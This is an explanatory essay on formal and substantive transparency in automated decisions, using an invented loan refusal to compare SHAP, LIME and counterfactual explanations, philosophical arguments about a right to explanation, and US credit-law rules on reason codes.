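# Formal and Substantive Transparency in Automated Decisions

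## What formal and substantive transparency are

Banks, employers, insurers and public agencies use computer systems to decide who gets a loan, an interview, a policy or a benefit. An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or that relies heavily on the system's output. The person it concerns is the decision subject. Organisations can be open about these decisions in two ways. Formal transparency is disclosure whose presence and content someone can check against a written standard. Substantive transparency is explanation that gives the decision subject enough context to understand and question the decision.

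Some writers define automated decisions more narrowly. Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence*, reserve the term for processes with no human involvement. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely" on automated processing, and *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) points out that much real automation supplements human judgment and so appears to escape the rule. A narrow definition also excludes most of the machine learning that Coglianese and Lehr (2019), in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, found in American government, because it did not determine the final action. It pointed inspectors to restaurants or picked out tax returns for audit, and an official decided what to do next. The official's involvement may not help the decision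 subject much. Dutch tax authorities used a learning algorithm to help assess childcare benefits, and it disproportionately flagged citizens with a migration background. According to Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, officials told families who challenged the system that they could not see the algorithm's inputs.

### One refusal, two tests

Ruth, an invented applicant, asks a bank for a loan. The bank uses a scorecard, a table that gives points for facts about each applicant, called features. Ruth's points add up to 70, below the pass mark of 80, so the computer rejects her application.

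| Feature | Bank's figure for Ruth | Ruth's points | Average applicant's points | Most points possible | What would earn Ruth 10 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £24,000 | 20 | 30 | 40 | £32,000 |
| Length of credit history | 3 years | 15 | 20 | 25 | 8 years |
| Card use (share of limit owed) | 60% | 15 | 20 | 25 | Under 30% |
| Recent applications for credit | None | 20 | 15 | 20 | Nothing: already at the top |
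| Total | | 70 | 85 | 110 | |

Suppose a rule requires the bank to write to Ruth within thirty days and name the main factors behind the refusal. On day twelve, the bank sends a letter listing income, length of credit history, and card use. Lenders usually take such phrases from a standard list of reason codes. An inspector can check the letter against the rule without meeting Ruth and find that it meets every requirement, so it passes the formal test.

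Ruth does not know that she missed by ten points or what figures the bank held. Suppose one of those figures is wrong. She paid off most of her card balance in the spring and now owes 20% of her limit, but the card company never updated the file, which still shows 60%. With the right figure, she would have scored 80 and got the loan. The letter fails the substantive test because it gives her no reason to look for the error.

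A decision can also be substantively transparent without being formally transparent. Suppose a bank employee rings Ruth, goes through the four figures with her, hears about the balance and has the score run again. Ruth has then had about as much substantive transparency as anyone could want, but the bank has still broken the rule if nobody posts the letter.

A Spanish case shows that a contract term can pass a test of formal transparency and fail one of substantive transparency, though it concerned mortgages rather than automated decisions. Many Spanish variable-rate mortgages contained a "floor" clause. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Joint Cases C-154/15* (2016) explains that borrowers with this clause kept paying a minimum rate even when market rates fell below it. On 9 May 2013, Spain's Supreme Court accepted that the banks had met the requirements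 for including the clauses in the contracts, which it linked to "formal or documentary" transparency. But it struck the clauses down because they failed a second test, of "material" transparency, which asks whether a borrower could easily know the economic and legal burden of the deal.

Domínguez Yamasaki (2017), in *La aparente corrección parcial del control de transparencia*, thinks the court's split is artificial. Spanish law already required standard terms to be clear, concrete and simple, and it required the notary to warn borrowers expressly about limits on the rate. On this view, such duties shouldn't be treated as mere paperwork. The objection is a good one, and it applies beyond mortgages, because a written standard can itself require that people understand. But somebody then has to establish whether they did, and an inspector can't do that from the document alone.

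### How the explanation methods work

Anyone with the table can see where the 70 on Ruth's scorecard came from without any special technique. Many organisations use models with too many interacting parts for that, and computer scientists have developed methods for explaining such models' outputs from the outside. The scorecard is convenient for trying these methods because their answers can be checked by hand.

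Feature attribution gives each feature a share of the credit or blame for an output. The best-known version is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017. It adapts a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a game among players who cooperate. Begin with a comparison case, say the average applicant. Swap in Ruth's features one at a time and record how far each swap moves the output. Then do the same for every possible order of swapping, and take the average. In symbols, the share of feature $i$ is

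$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, $S$ is any group of them that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the output when the features in $S$ take Ruth's values and the rest take the average applicant's.

The order makes no difference to Ruth's score because the points are added together. Income contributes −10, length of history −5, card use −5 and recent applications +5. The total is −15, which is the difference between Ruth's score of 70 and the average applicant's 85.

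Ask about the decision instead of the score, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0, and the order starts to matter. Swapping in Ruth's income first takes the average applicant from 85 to 75, a refusal. Swapping in her credit history first only brings the total down to 80, which still passes. Over all 24 orders, income averages −5/6, history and card use −1/6 each, and recent applications +1/6. So income accounts for two thirds of Ruth's net shortfall in points and five sixths of the refusal. Both figures are correct. They answer different questions, and a customer who receives a bar chart with no label cannot tell which one the bank asked. (In practice SHAP software usually compares against a sample of people instead of one average person, and it often estimates the shares, since thirty features already make about a billion groups.)

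LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, produces the same sort of answer by a different method. The software makes many altered copies of Ruth's data and runs each through the model. It then fits a simple formula, typically a short weighted sum, to the results, counting the copies nearest to hers most heavily. The weights in that formula are the explanation. Somebody has to decide what "near" means, and that choice affects the explanation. If every copy is so close to Ruth's data that the model refuses them all, the yes-or-no answers don't vary and the formula has no differences to fit. As the copies spread wider, the weights describe people less and less like her.

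Both methods therefore raise the question of faithfulness, or how closely an explanation matches what the model computed. *Get Your Act Together* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) notes that explanations generated directly from a simple model's workings are truthful by design, while those inferred after the fact may distort the model's reasoning.

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of how the input would have had to differ for the decision to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) brought the idea into the debate over the GDPR in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a lender turns down a borrower with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted them with an income of £45,000. The general form lists the values of certain variables and the resulting score, then gives other values that would have produced a different score with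 everything else held constant. The organisation does not have to reveal the model's internal logic, which is much of the appeal for lenders with trade secrets.

Three such statements are true for Ruth: she would have got the loan with an income of £32,000, with eight years of credit history, or with card use under 30%. The usual ideal is for the bank to send the one that describes the "closest possible world", meaning the smallest change that would have got her the loan. But eight thousand pounds and five years have no common unit, so someone must choose how to measure distance. Wachter and colleagues leave that choice to the circumstances of the case, including how far the person can change each variable. They think several varied counterfactuals will often help more than the single closest one. They also say that these statements describe the model and need not describe the world. A counterfactual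 holds everything else constant, but a better-paid job may well cut short the employment record that another lender looks at.

Computer scientists use the phrase "formal explanation" in a different sense, for a technique from logic. A formal explanation in this sense is a set of features that guarantees the output whatever values the other features take, and that loses this guarantee if any feature is removed. Ruth's set is income, history and card use. Those three give her 50 points and recent applications can add at most 20, so her score cannot go above 70, which is still a refusal. If any one of the three could vary, she could pass. "Formal" here refers to mathematical proof, not to a disclosure rule, and a bank could prove such a result without telling Ruth anything.

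### Justification, recourse and contestability

None of this settles whether the bank was right to refuse. A justification consists of reasons why a decision, or the use of a model, is right or lawful, as distinct from how the output came about. In Ruth's case it would have to cover why the pass mark is 80, what a long credit history has to do with repaying a loan, and whether the law lets the bank count these facts. Even a perfectly faithful SHAP chart covers none of this. Busuioc and colleagues recount that Dutch officials reportedly defended their benefit decisions "because the algorithm said so", which describes where the answer came from but doesn't justify it.

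Recourse is advice on what a person can change to get a better decision next time. Contestability is a person's ability to challenge a past decision with evidence and have it overturned if it is wrong. Wachter and colleagues want counterfactuals to support recourse and contestability as well as understanding, and Ruth's card shows how one sentence might do both. "With card use under 30% we would have approved you" gives recourse to an applicant who really owes 60% of the limit, but since Ruth owes 20%, it gives her a clue that the bank made a mistake.

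It is only a clue, though, because to contest the decision she also needs the figure the bank held, a way to show it is false, and someone with the power to rerun the score. Of the three counterfactuals, the one about income gives her nothing to contest, because the bank's figure for her income is right. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) describes the GDPR's safeguards as ways for people to verify an automated decision's accuracy and relevance. Ruth's complaint about the card balance concerns accuracy. A challenge to relevance is closer to a demand for justification, and she might make one even if every figure on her file were correct.

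An organisation can offer recourse but withhold contestability with few people noticing, because advice on how to improve seems generous. Gyevnar and colleagues relay a related warning from the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale that a law might end up permitting poor automated decisions as long as the person gets "some" explanation, even one that is useless for a challenge. Whether an explanation can support a challenge is partly a mathematical question, and there are now proofs about it.

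### Where the distinction comes from

No single text introduced the distinction between formal and substantive transparency in automated decisions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* finds little consensus on what algorithmic transparency means. Several related distinctions exist, each with a slightly different dividing line.

The closest parallel comes from the study of public finance. In *Varieties of Transparency* (2006), David Heald separated nominal from effective transparency. *The Uses and Abuses of Transparency* (Heald 2022) defines nominal transparency as apparent compliance with laws, regulations and standards, where the information does not reach its audience because of obstacles to understanding. Transparency is effective only if the audience can get the information, understand it and use it. Heald also describes how the two can diverge. Both rise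 at first, but as organisations learn what earns a good score, nominal transparency keeps rising while effective transparency peaks and falls. Heald calls the gap the "transparency illusion". His example is the United Kingdom, which does well in international ratings of budget openness although its Treasury has spent decades keeping public-private partnerships off the government's balance sheet.

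Heald's nominal transparency is a failure by definition, but a formally transparent letter can satisfy the inspector and also help Ruth. It therefore makes sense to test the same document separately for formal and substantive transparency, which Heald's terms would not allow.

Coglianese and Lehr divide transparency by content. "Fishbowl" transparency lets the public see what government is doing, through open meetings, records and published notices. The name dates back to a 1983 memo by William Ruckelshaus, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency. "Reasoned" transparency means that government explains why it acted, a contrast Coglianese had drawn in 2009. Reasoned transparency is much closer to justification than to substantive transparency, and its natural audience is a court. Coglianese and Lehr argue that an agency can meet the legal requirement to give reasons by explaining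 an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. But they grant that if the aviation regulator chose pilots by algorithm, it could not give an intuitive account of exactly why any one applicant was rejected, which is the kind of account Ruth wants.

Busuioc and colleagues, by contrast, distinguish a logic of disclosure, in which outsiders see the documents or data themselves, from a logic of communication, in which the organisation describes what it has kept hidden. Explanations are a form of communication, and the organisation chooses what goes in them, often with no outside check on their accuracy. This makes it harder to treat substantive transparency as simply the better kind, because a clear, well-pitched explanation can be false. Ruth could not detect that from the explanation alone, but a journalist or an auditor with the raw records might.

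The terms "formal" and "substantive" were used earlier in theories of equality. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, contrasts formal algorithmic fairness, which concerns only whether like cases are treated alike at the moment of decision, with substantive algorithmic fairness, which also covers the social conditions around that moment. A college that judges every applicant by the same grades and test scores satisfies formal equality but still passes on the inequality of the schools they came from. Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, use doctrines of equal opportunity to draw a similar distinction between fair contests at particular decision points and fair chances over a lifetime. Here "formal" means narrow in scope, and does not imply that anyone can check the result against a written rule. The suspicion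 that a procedure can fully meet its own standards and still fail to serve its purpose also applies to transparency. Green also denies that a mathematical model could capture the substantive side, and a version of this dispute continues in debates about transparency.

More recent work focuses on the audience. Felzmann and colleagues treat transparency as a relation between discloser and recipient, so how people interpret the information matters as much as its release. They contrast this with views concerned only with information, including "inspectability", which means letting a third party examine a system against defined standards and so comes close to formal transparency. In *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) require "meaningful" transparency to be technically feasible, connect with people's lives, and make some action possible.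 More detail does not guarantee any of these. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), on the public registers in which governments list their algorithms, cites a finding by Norval and colleagues that highly technical disclosure can disempower the people it concerns.

### Three levels of evaluation

If substantive transparency depends on what a person can understand and do, it has to be tested, and the tests vary widely in cost and in what they can show. In *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed the standard classification, which sorts tests by whether people take part and how realistic the task is.

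Functionally grounded evaluation uses a measurable property as a proxy for the quality of an explanation, without testing it on people. With Ruth's bank, a researcher might alter the features that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the score changes as much as the ranking implies. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, and they suit questions of faithfulness. They cannot show whether Ruth would understand the explanation, and Doshi-Velez and Kim thought them most appropriate where earlier studies with people had already validated that kind of explanation.

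Human-grounded evaluation has people do a simplified task. Volunteers might read Ruth's letter and predict whether the bank would accept someone with the same income and history but card use of 20%. A correct prediction is evidence that they understand something about the model. But the volunteers have not just been refused a loan, and they are not being asked to find an error in their own file.

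At the application-grounded level, real users carry out the real task. Doshi-Velez and Kim were thinking of experts such as doctors making diagnoses with a system's help. For contestability, the real users are refused applicants, and the task is to work out whether the decision was wrong and get it changed. A bank could send half of them the short letter and the other half the same letter with the figures it held, then count how many in each group found a genuine error and had the decision reversed. The bank would need many applicants like Ruth, and it would have to know independently which files contained mistakes.

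## Philosophical arguments about what people are owed

Testing whether Ruth understands her letter makes sense only if the bank owes her some understanding, and philosophers disagree about whether it does. An explanation could be good for her without the bank having a duty to provide it. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) adopts the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that a right limits what decision-makers may do, and that a proposed right must pass three tests. It must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only burdens that nobody affected, including the bank, could reasonably reject. Most of the disagreement concerns the last two tests.

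### Informed self-advocacy

Vredenburgh appeals to people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", a group of abilities they need when dealing with institutions: to put their interests to whoever makes the rules, to adjust their conduct to the rules, and to get mistakes and unfairness corrected. Josef K., in Kafka's *The Trial*, can do none of this. The police arrest him without naming a charge, and he dies without learning it.

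The next premise limits the argument to institutions that are hierarchical and non-voluntary. In a hierarchy, some people make rules for others, and knowledge of the rules is spread across the organisation. An institution is non-voluntary if people cannot avoid its coercive or manipulative power, or if it distributes goods that matter to justice. Private companies can qualify. Ruth could try another bank, but she may not be able to carry out her plans without credit from some lender.

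Vredenburgh argues that opacity threatens this interest. In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a model that scored schoolteachers, and used its scores in deciding whom to dismiss. The model was complex and proprietary, and dismissed teachers could find nobody to explain what had happened. The argument also applies to institutions staffed only by people, such as Kafka's court.

Vredenburgh must still show that people need explanations, since evidence of wrongdoing might be enough. Kyle Behm applied for a string of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest score, on a personality test. Behm never got an explanation, but the score and his diagnosis of bipolar disorder were enough evidence for his father, a retired lawyer, to complain of discrimination to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Vredenburgh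 replies that most applicants don't have a lawyer for a father. Someone who learns that she was denied a job because of her credit score is unlikely to know that employers use the score as a stand-in for trustworthiness, let alone that it is a doubtful one.

To correct a mistake or argue about a rule, people need to know the rule and the main reasons for it. To plan, they need the rule and some reliable information about what tends to produce the result the institution wants, such as repaying a loan. Vredenburgh wants this information to be about people in general, unlike a counterfactual, which is about one model and one applicant. An applicant who knows only the model's proxies may change only those proxies.

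The hardest objection to answer is that explanations tailored to each person would burden decision-makers too much, while simple ones might be useless to the people who get them. Vredenburgh proposes requiring high-level descriptions of the rules and providing free experts who help people use them. An Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments shows how a general description can be enough. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, so it credited seasonal workers with earnings in fortnights when they had earned little or nothing. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debt notices without knowing the details of their own case.

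How useful a description is depends largely on how detailed it is. If Ruth's bank published its whole scorecard, she could add up her own points, get 80, and conclude that something was wrong with her file without seeing it. If the bank said only that it favours good incomes and low card use, she would probably agree with the policy and learn nothing. Vredenburgh accepts that some models have no accurate short description. If such a model distributes harms or entitlements and the stakes are high, using it violates the right if people cannot learn how to conform to its rules. For benefits, a less precise account may be enough, as long as everybody is equally well placed to use it.

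### Planning a life

Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, concentrates on the forward-looking part of this interest. The argument runs as follows:

1. People shape their lives partly by preparing for weighty decisions about them.
2. They can prepare only if they know what causes those decisions to go one way or the other.
3. A system is opaque to someone to the extent that they cannot grasp the causes of its outcomes.
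4. So opacity in life-changing decisions undermines people's ability to shape their lives, which is to say their autonomy.

For Vaassen, roughly, a factor is a cause of an outcome, and so helps to explain it, if changing that factor while leaving other causes alone goes with a change in the outcome or its probability.

To separate the point from other worries about opacity, Vaassen imagines GOV-1, an algorithm that uses a questionnaire to select candidates for every government job. No team of humans or rival algorithm chooses better. Rejected applicants can have their case reconsidered by other means, and the government is accountable for any mistakes. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers. A student who wants to work for the government can't tell whether to take an extra maths course, join an exchange programme or stay in the student union. The example shows that this problem can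 remain even when an algorithm is accurate and fair and people have a right of appeal.

An explanation that helps people plan has to be available before they apply and identify patterns that hold across many circumstances. Vaassen's example of a useless pattern is that having a Twitter handle without numerals raises the chances of one narrow group of applicants by 0.02 percent. A useful one would be that the system almost never accepts anyone without a degree. People don't need to know which nodes in a neural network fired. Like Wachter and colleagues, Vaassen wants people to have a choice of routes to a favorable decision.

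In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk describes a drawback of this kind of help, using the example of a child-protection system that tells parents what they must do to keep their child. They might have to keep appointments, give up alcohol or move house. The advice helps parents get what they want, but they must take it on authority, and the state gains a say in how they live. Offering more options reduces this problem but does not remove it, because somebody still chooses the options. Ruth's complaint is different, because she has already done what the scorecard requires, and better planning would not have saved her.

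### Power that the public can check

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, starts from power rather than from the person refused. Someone has power over others when they can shape those people's prospects, options or attitudes and those people cannot do the same to them. Lazar thinks such power always needs justifying in a democracy, because it exposes people to wrongful interference and sets some above others. Good ends are not enough on their own to justify it. Those who govern must also act in the right way, which Lazar calls procedural legitimacy, and have the right to act at all, which comes from democratic authorisation.

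The link to explanation is a requirement of publicity, which holds that the people who authorise power must be able to tell whether its holders are using it properly. Lazar supports this with an example in which a town appoints a hundred special constables by a secret computer draw and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up some rubbish that you didn't drop. The constable cannot prove the appointment, and Lazar concludes that the town failed to confer any authority because it made the appointments in secret. An agency that decides by computer is in a similar position if nobody outside it can establish how its system works or who controls it.

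On this view, the agency owes explanations mainly to the political community. It must be able to explain particular decisions when asked, but it need not explain each one as it happens, and an account of the whole system is often enough. Explanations must give a reasonably competent citizen what they need to judge legitimacy and authority. According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), Lazar wants an account of the system to cover the decision rules, the suitability of the training data as evidence, the robustness of the process, and whether the system makes the right decisions for the right reasons.

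Ruth might do badly out of this, because a bank could satisfy a public inquiry into its scorecard and still send the same uninformative letter. Lazar counts due process among the conditions of legitimacy, so that a person facing an adverse decision can see the evidence and mount a defence. That would get Ruth the 60% figure, but first somebody would have to show that the bank governs her. Lazar defines governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms that determine how an institution functions. Public agencies and social media companies that police speech clearly do this, but it is less clear that one lender among many does.

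Pamuk objects that a system can pass Lazar's procedural tests and still deserve the public's anger. When the UK government cancelled A-levels, the main school-leaving exams, during the pandemic, it used an algorithm to predict grades, drawing on each school's past results. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost most. The education secretary had authorised the work, the algorithm followed rules, and it did not discriminate on any legally protected ground. Two senior officials resigned after the protests. Lazar could answer that the system failed a separate test, because it served its ends badly. But the explanation he requires concerns only legitimacy and authority, so it might not have exposed the fault. Pamuk wants officials to defend the system's purpose, the target it optimises, how well its training served that target,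 and who gains and loses.

### Causes and reasons

Pamuk is asking for a justification, which an account of causes does not supply. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, describes a lender that tells a mortgage applicant that her lack of long-term loan history made the difference. Even if this is true, she can't tell whether the refusal was fair, because the lender might count loan history because it shows how responsibly people use credit or because it correlates with wealth.

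Knowing an algorithm's full formula would not be enough for substantive transparency. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported on an American healthcare algorithm that chose patients for extra help by predicting what their care would cost. Anyone who read that description would know what the algorithm was doing, but not that it underestimated Black patients' needs because the health system had spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. The researchers had to compare costs with illness to discover this, and they could call it a problem only if they held that help should go to the sickest.

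In 2021, Michele Loi and colleagues proposed "design publicity" as a way to justify automated decisions. The organisation publishes its system's goal, a measure of success, and evidence of how well the system does by that measure. Ruth's bank would explain that its scorecard is meant to predict who will default, and would report how often it is wrong. This might justify using the scorecard even though some refusals will turn out to be mistakes. But it would not justify refusing Ruth, because she should have passed under the scorecard's own rules.

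Some philosophers go further and argue that if a decision can be justified, no one needs to know how the computer reached its answer. A second program could write reasons for each recommendation, whether or not the first program relied on them, and an official would accept the recommendation only if the reasons were good. But a bank might require 80 points from most applicants and 90 from one ethnic group, and every letter could cite a pass mark that sounded sensible. Defenders reply that auditors can compare the reasons across cases and catch the inconsistency. They also hold that the reasoning that must be fair is the official's, since the official makes the decision. Both replies assume diligence, because officials would have to read the reasons critically instead of approving anything that is fluently written. Ruth's bank has no such official, since its computer rejects applicants by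 itself.

### Judging outcomes instead

Taylor agrees that explanations would be valuable but doubts that anyone can supply the ones that matter. In complex models, it may not be possible to identify reliably which factors made a difference. Even when it is possible, people often want to know the reason behind a factor, and a computer has no reasons. Taylor compares asking a computer for its reasons to asking a cloud why it rained on you. If companies did provide all these explanations, the public would be scrutinising them far more closely than it ever scrutinised bank managers. Taylor therefore recommends judging automated systems by their results. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is enough to justify a political response, however the system works internally.

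The point about reasons is a weaker objection to a right to explanation than it looks. People chose the pass mark on Ruth's scorecard, and they can explain why. Taylor grants that a system may reflect the reasons of the organisation behind it, but adds that organisations usually hide those reasons too. This secrecy is a poor reason to give up on explanation, since a right to explanation is a proposal to make organisations disclose their reasons.

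Outcome data also mainly show aggregate patterns. Even if the bank's refusals predicted default very well and fell evenly on every group, Ruth would still have lost a loan because of an out-of-date card balance, and no table of outcomes would reveal it. Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would serve fairness and autonomy, and that a developed proposal would have to show this. Outcomes are more useful against discrimination, which is hard to see in a single case. In US employment law, as Vredenburgh describes it, a troubling statistical pattern in hiring obliges the employer to justify the practice, so studying outcomes leads to an explanation rather than replacing it.

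### Whether machines face a higher standard

Vaassen reports a 2019 objection by John Zerilli and colleagues that demanding full transparency from computers would hold them to a double standard, because human decision-makers are opaque too. Courts rely on judges without knowing how their brains work, and a rejected job applicant is told that her references were unconvincing, not what happened in the committee members' brains.

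This is a strong argument against requiring organisations to publish every parameter. It does little to weaken the arguments above, because none of them is for such a requirement. GOV-1 would be just as objectionable if it were a committee that never revealed its criteria. Vredenburgh applies the right to human institutions from the start, and points out that British employers must already give particular reasons for a dismissal if the employee asks. Pamuk thinks machines warrant extra concern in some respects. Automation can remove the conversation in which a person argues her own case, and when people follow a model's advice, its predictions become more accurate, which makes the system harder to reform.

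Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that defenders of such a right demand more justification for some automated decisions than for decisions in similar areas of social and natural science policy, without a good basis for the distinction. They also examine the most popular versions of the right, including a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole system. They argue that each version is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or worse than other ways of securing the same good.

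They make an exception for cases where only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but consider these too rare and scattered to support a right. Ruth's may well be such a case. Rarity alone does not quite rule out a right, because nobody knows in advance which files contain an old card balance, so the bank cannot give explanations only to the people who need them. But it could check the balances itself before refusing anyone. If that caught more errors at less cost, explanation would fail the second of Vredenburgh's tests, at least as a way of correcting mistakes.

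### Experts and appeals

Another objection is that ordinary people cannot use the information, so their trust should rest on experts who check the systems for them. Vredenburgh partly agrees. People have other things to do than study every institution that affects them, so the right includes free help from experts and advocates. When Indiana tried automating its welfare eligibility process, claimants received notices citing a "failure to cooperate", but they had no caseworker to call to find out which document or signature was missing. An expert who hears from many claimants can also notice patterns that no single claimant could. But these experts help people use explanations, so their involvement does not justify withholding explanations.

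Pamuk worries about the power experts acquire. The companies that build a system often supply the people who interpret it, and the officials who use it may not understand it well enough to disagree. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has been remarkably open about the tool it uses to score the risk to children reported to its welfare service. It made much of its data public, shared its methods and commissioned outside evaluations. Researchers still disagree about whether the tool's predictions are racially biased, and Pamuk complains that officials have not defended their aims in a forum that would reach the families most affected. Expert checks may also not answer the decision subject's question. An auditor can establish whether the scorecard predicts default, but Ruth can tell what she owes on her card without any training.

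In *Artificial intelligence and the value of transparency* (2021), Joel Walmsley suggests a different substitute, which is to give people the means to challenge an output even when nobody can understand how the system reached it. This could work well for Ruth. If she could insist that a person recheck her file against current records, that person would find the error without needing an explanation of the score. She would need some reason to ask, though, and Vredenburgh observes that an appeals process is useless to people who don't know whether to appeal. Automatic review of every refusal would remove the need for a reason, but it would take more work. The ability to challenge decisions would not help GOV-1's applicants, who already have a right of redress and still don't know what to study. Contestability can sometimes replace understanding when people want to correct a decision, but not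 when they want to plan.

### What argument can settle

Philosophical arguments can show that two things are distinct. An invented case like GOV-1 is good evidence that a right of appeal does not protect planning, because Vaassen can stipulate that everything else works. Taylor's mortgage example similarly shows that a true account of what caused a decision can leave open whether the decision was fair. Such arguments can also settle what would count as success. If the bank owes Ruth a chance to correct mistakes, a study that finds customers pleased with their letters does not show that the bank has met that duty.

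These philosophical arguments cannot show that explanations work. Vredenburgh's case against relying on mere evidence assumes that people who know a rule and its reasons will detect unfairness they would otherwise miss. Its support is Kyle Behm's case and imagined versions of it in which his father is less able to help. The claim about cost relies partly on existing laws that require explanations, including the American rule that lenders give the "principal reasons" for a refusal. Those laws show that companies can bear the duty as they now carry it out, which in credit may mean sending a letter like Ruth's, but a duty that actually let people correct errors might cost more.

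Other claims are openly empirical. Vaassen says that researchers need to investigate case by case whether current methods can reliably find the right patterns in opaque models. Pamuk accepts that public justification empowers people only where there is a critical audience and some effective way to sanction officials. Testing Karlan and Kugelberg's claim about rarity would require counting the wrongful refusals that only an explanation would have exposed, and the people affected may never have noticed those errors.

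## Legal and technical standards that can be checked

Philosophers disagree about whether a bank owes Ruth an explanation, but American lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit. Congress added this requirement in 1976 to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. The Senate committee behind the amendments expected that lenders would find it harder to discriminate if they had to state their reasons. It also wanted people who, like Ruth, were refused because of wrong information to have a chance to correct it.

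### Reason codes in American credit law

Regulation B turns the Act into detailed rules. A lender has thirty days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Under section 1002.9(b)(2), the lender cannot just say that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. Lenders mostly use reason codes instead, and a sample form attached to the regulation lists about two dozen of them beside tick boxes.

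The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, publishes official commentary on the reasons lenders must give for denying credit. Under its *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal factor, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant would not see how it relates to repayment. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender also "need not describe how or why" a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is enough, without adding that the residence was too short.

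For refusals based on a scorecard, the commentary describes two acceptable methods of selecting reasons. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average and picks the factors on which she fell furthest below it. One method uses the average for applicants whose totals were at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

Suppose the people who only just pass at Ruth's bank are mostly older customers with modest incomes, and all of them have the maximum points for credit history. Applicants in general are better off than this group.

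| Feature | Ruth's points | Average near the pass mark | Ruth's shortfall | Average of all applicants | Ruth's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 21 | 1 | 32 | 12 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 25 | 10 | 21 | 6 |
| Card use | 15 | 18 | 3 | 24 | 9 |
| Recent applications for credit | 20 | 17 | None (3 above) | 19 | None (1 above) |
| Total | 70 | 81 | 11 | 96 | 26 |

If the bank compares Ruth with applicants near the pass mark, its reasons are her history, card use and income, in that order. If it compares her with all applicants, the order reverses, although her file and the scorecard are the same. If the bank named only one reason, Ruth might conclude from the first letter that she should wait a few years and from the second that she needs a better-paid job.

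The date of the averages also matters, because the commentary lets lenders calculate them either when they develop the system or while they use it. The averages given earlier for Ruth's bank (30, 20, 20 and 15) could date from when it built the scorecard, before its applicants became better off. With those figures, income is still the top reason, but history and card use tie for second.

One order describes how Ruth differs from people who barely got a loan, and the other how she differs from a typical applicant, so neither is a mistake. An inspector with the scorecard and the averages could recalculate the reasons and confirm that the bank had followed an approved method. That is a stronger check than reading the letter, but it would not uncover the error in Ruth's file, because the bank did score her card use at 60% of the limit and a letter that lists card use accurately describes the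 scoring.

Another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, might help Ruth more. According to the CFPB, it requires lenders to disclose when they relied on information from an outside source, and to give any credit score they used along with the main factors that lowered it. This notice would at least point her towards the file containing the old balance. The lender must still send a statement of reasons for its own refusal, and sending only the factors behind a credit score does not meet that duty.

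### Complex models and the withdrawn circulars

Both methods assume that each factor adds its own points to the score. In a complex model, the effect of income may depend on everything else in the file, so there may be no separate points to compare. The commentary also allows any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either one. That test is loose, because the two methods can rank the same reasons in opposite orders, and it is hard to apply to a model that neither method works on. A lender might use SHAP instead. On a simple scorecard like Ruth's, SHAP gives the same shortfalls as the all-applicants method if the comparison case is the average applicant. On a complex model, the choice of comparison case matters just as much, and the result is harder to check.

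In May 2022, the CFPB issued a circular, a policy statement for the authorities that enforce consumer finance law. In it, the agency said that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific and accurate reasons, and that a lender's failure to understand its own model is no defence. In a September 2023 circular on the sample form, it said that lenders could not tick the closest printed phrase if it did not reflect the real reason. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of what they bought and where, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

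The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, but the duty they interpreted remains. Under the statute, a statement of reasons is adequate only if it contains "the specific reasons for the adverse action taken", and the commentary still requires those reasons to be accurate. The withdrawal removed the agency's explicit answer about complex models and its examples of how much detail counts as specific. Lenders therefore have a little more room to argue that vague reasons are enough, but the law does not exempt them from the duty because their models are complicated.

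### Newer laws in Europe and America

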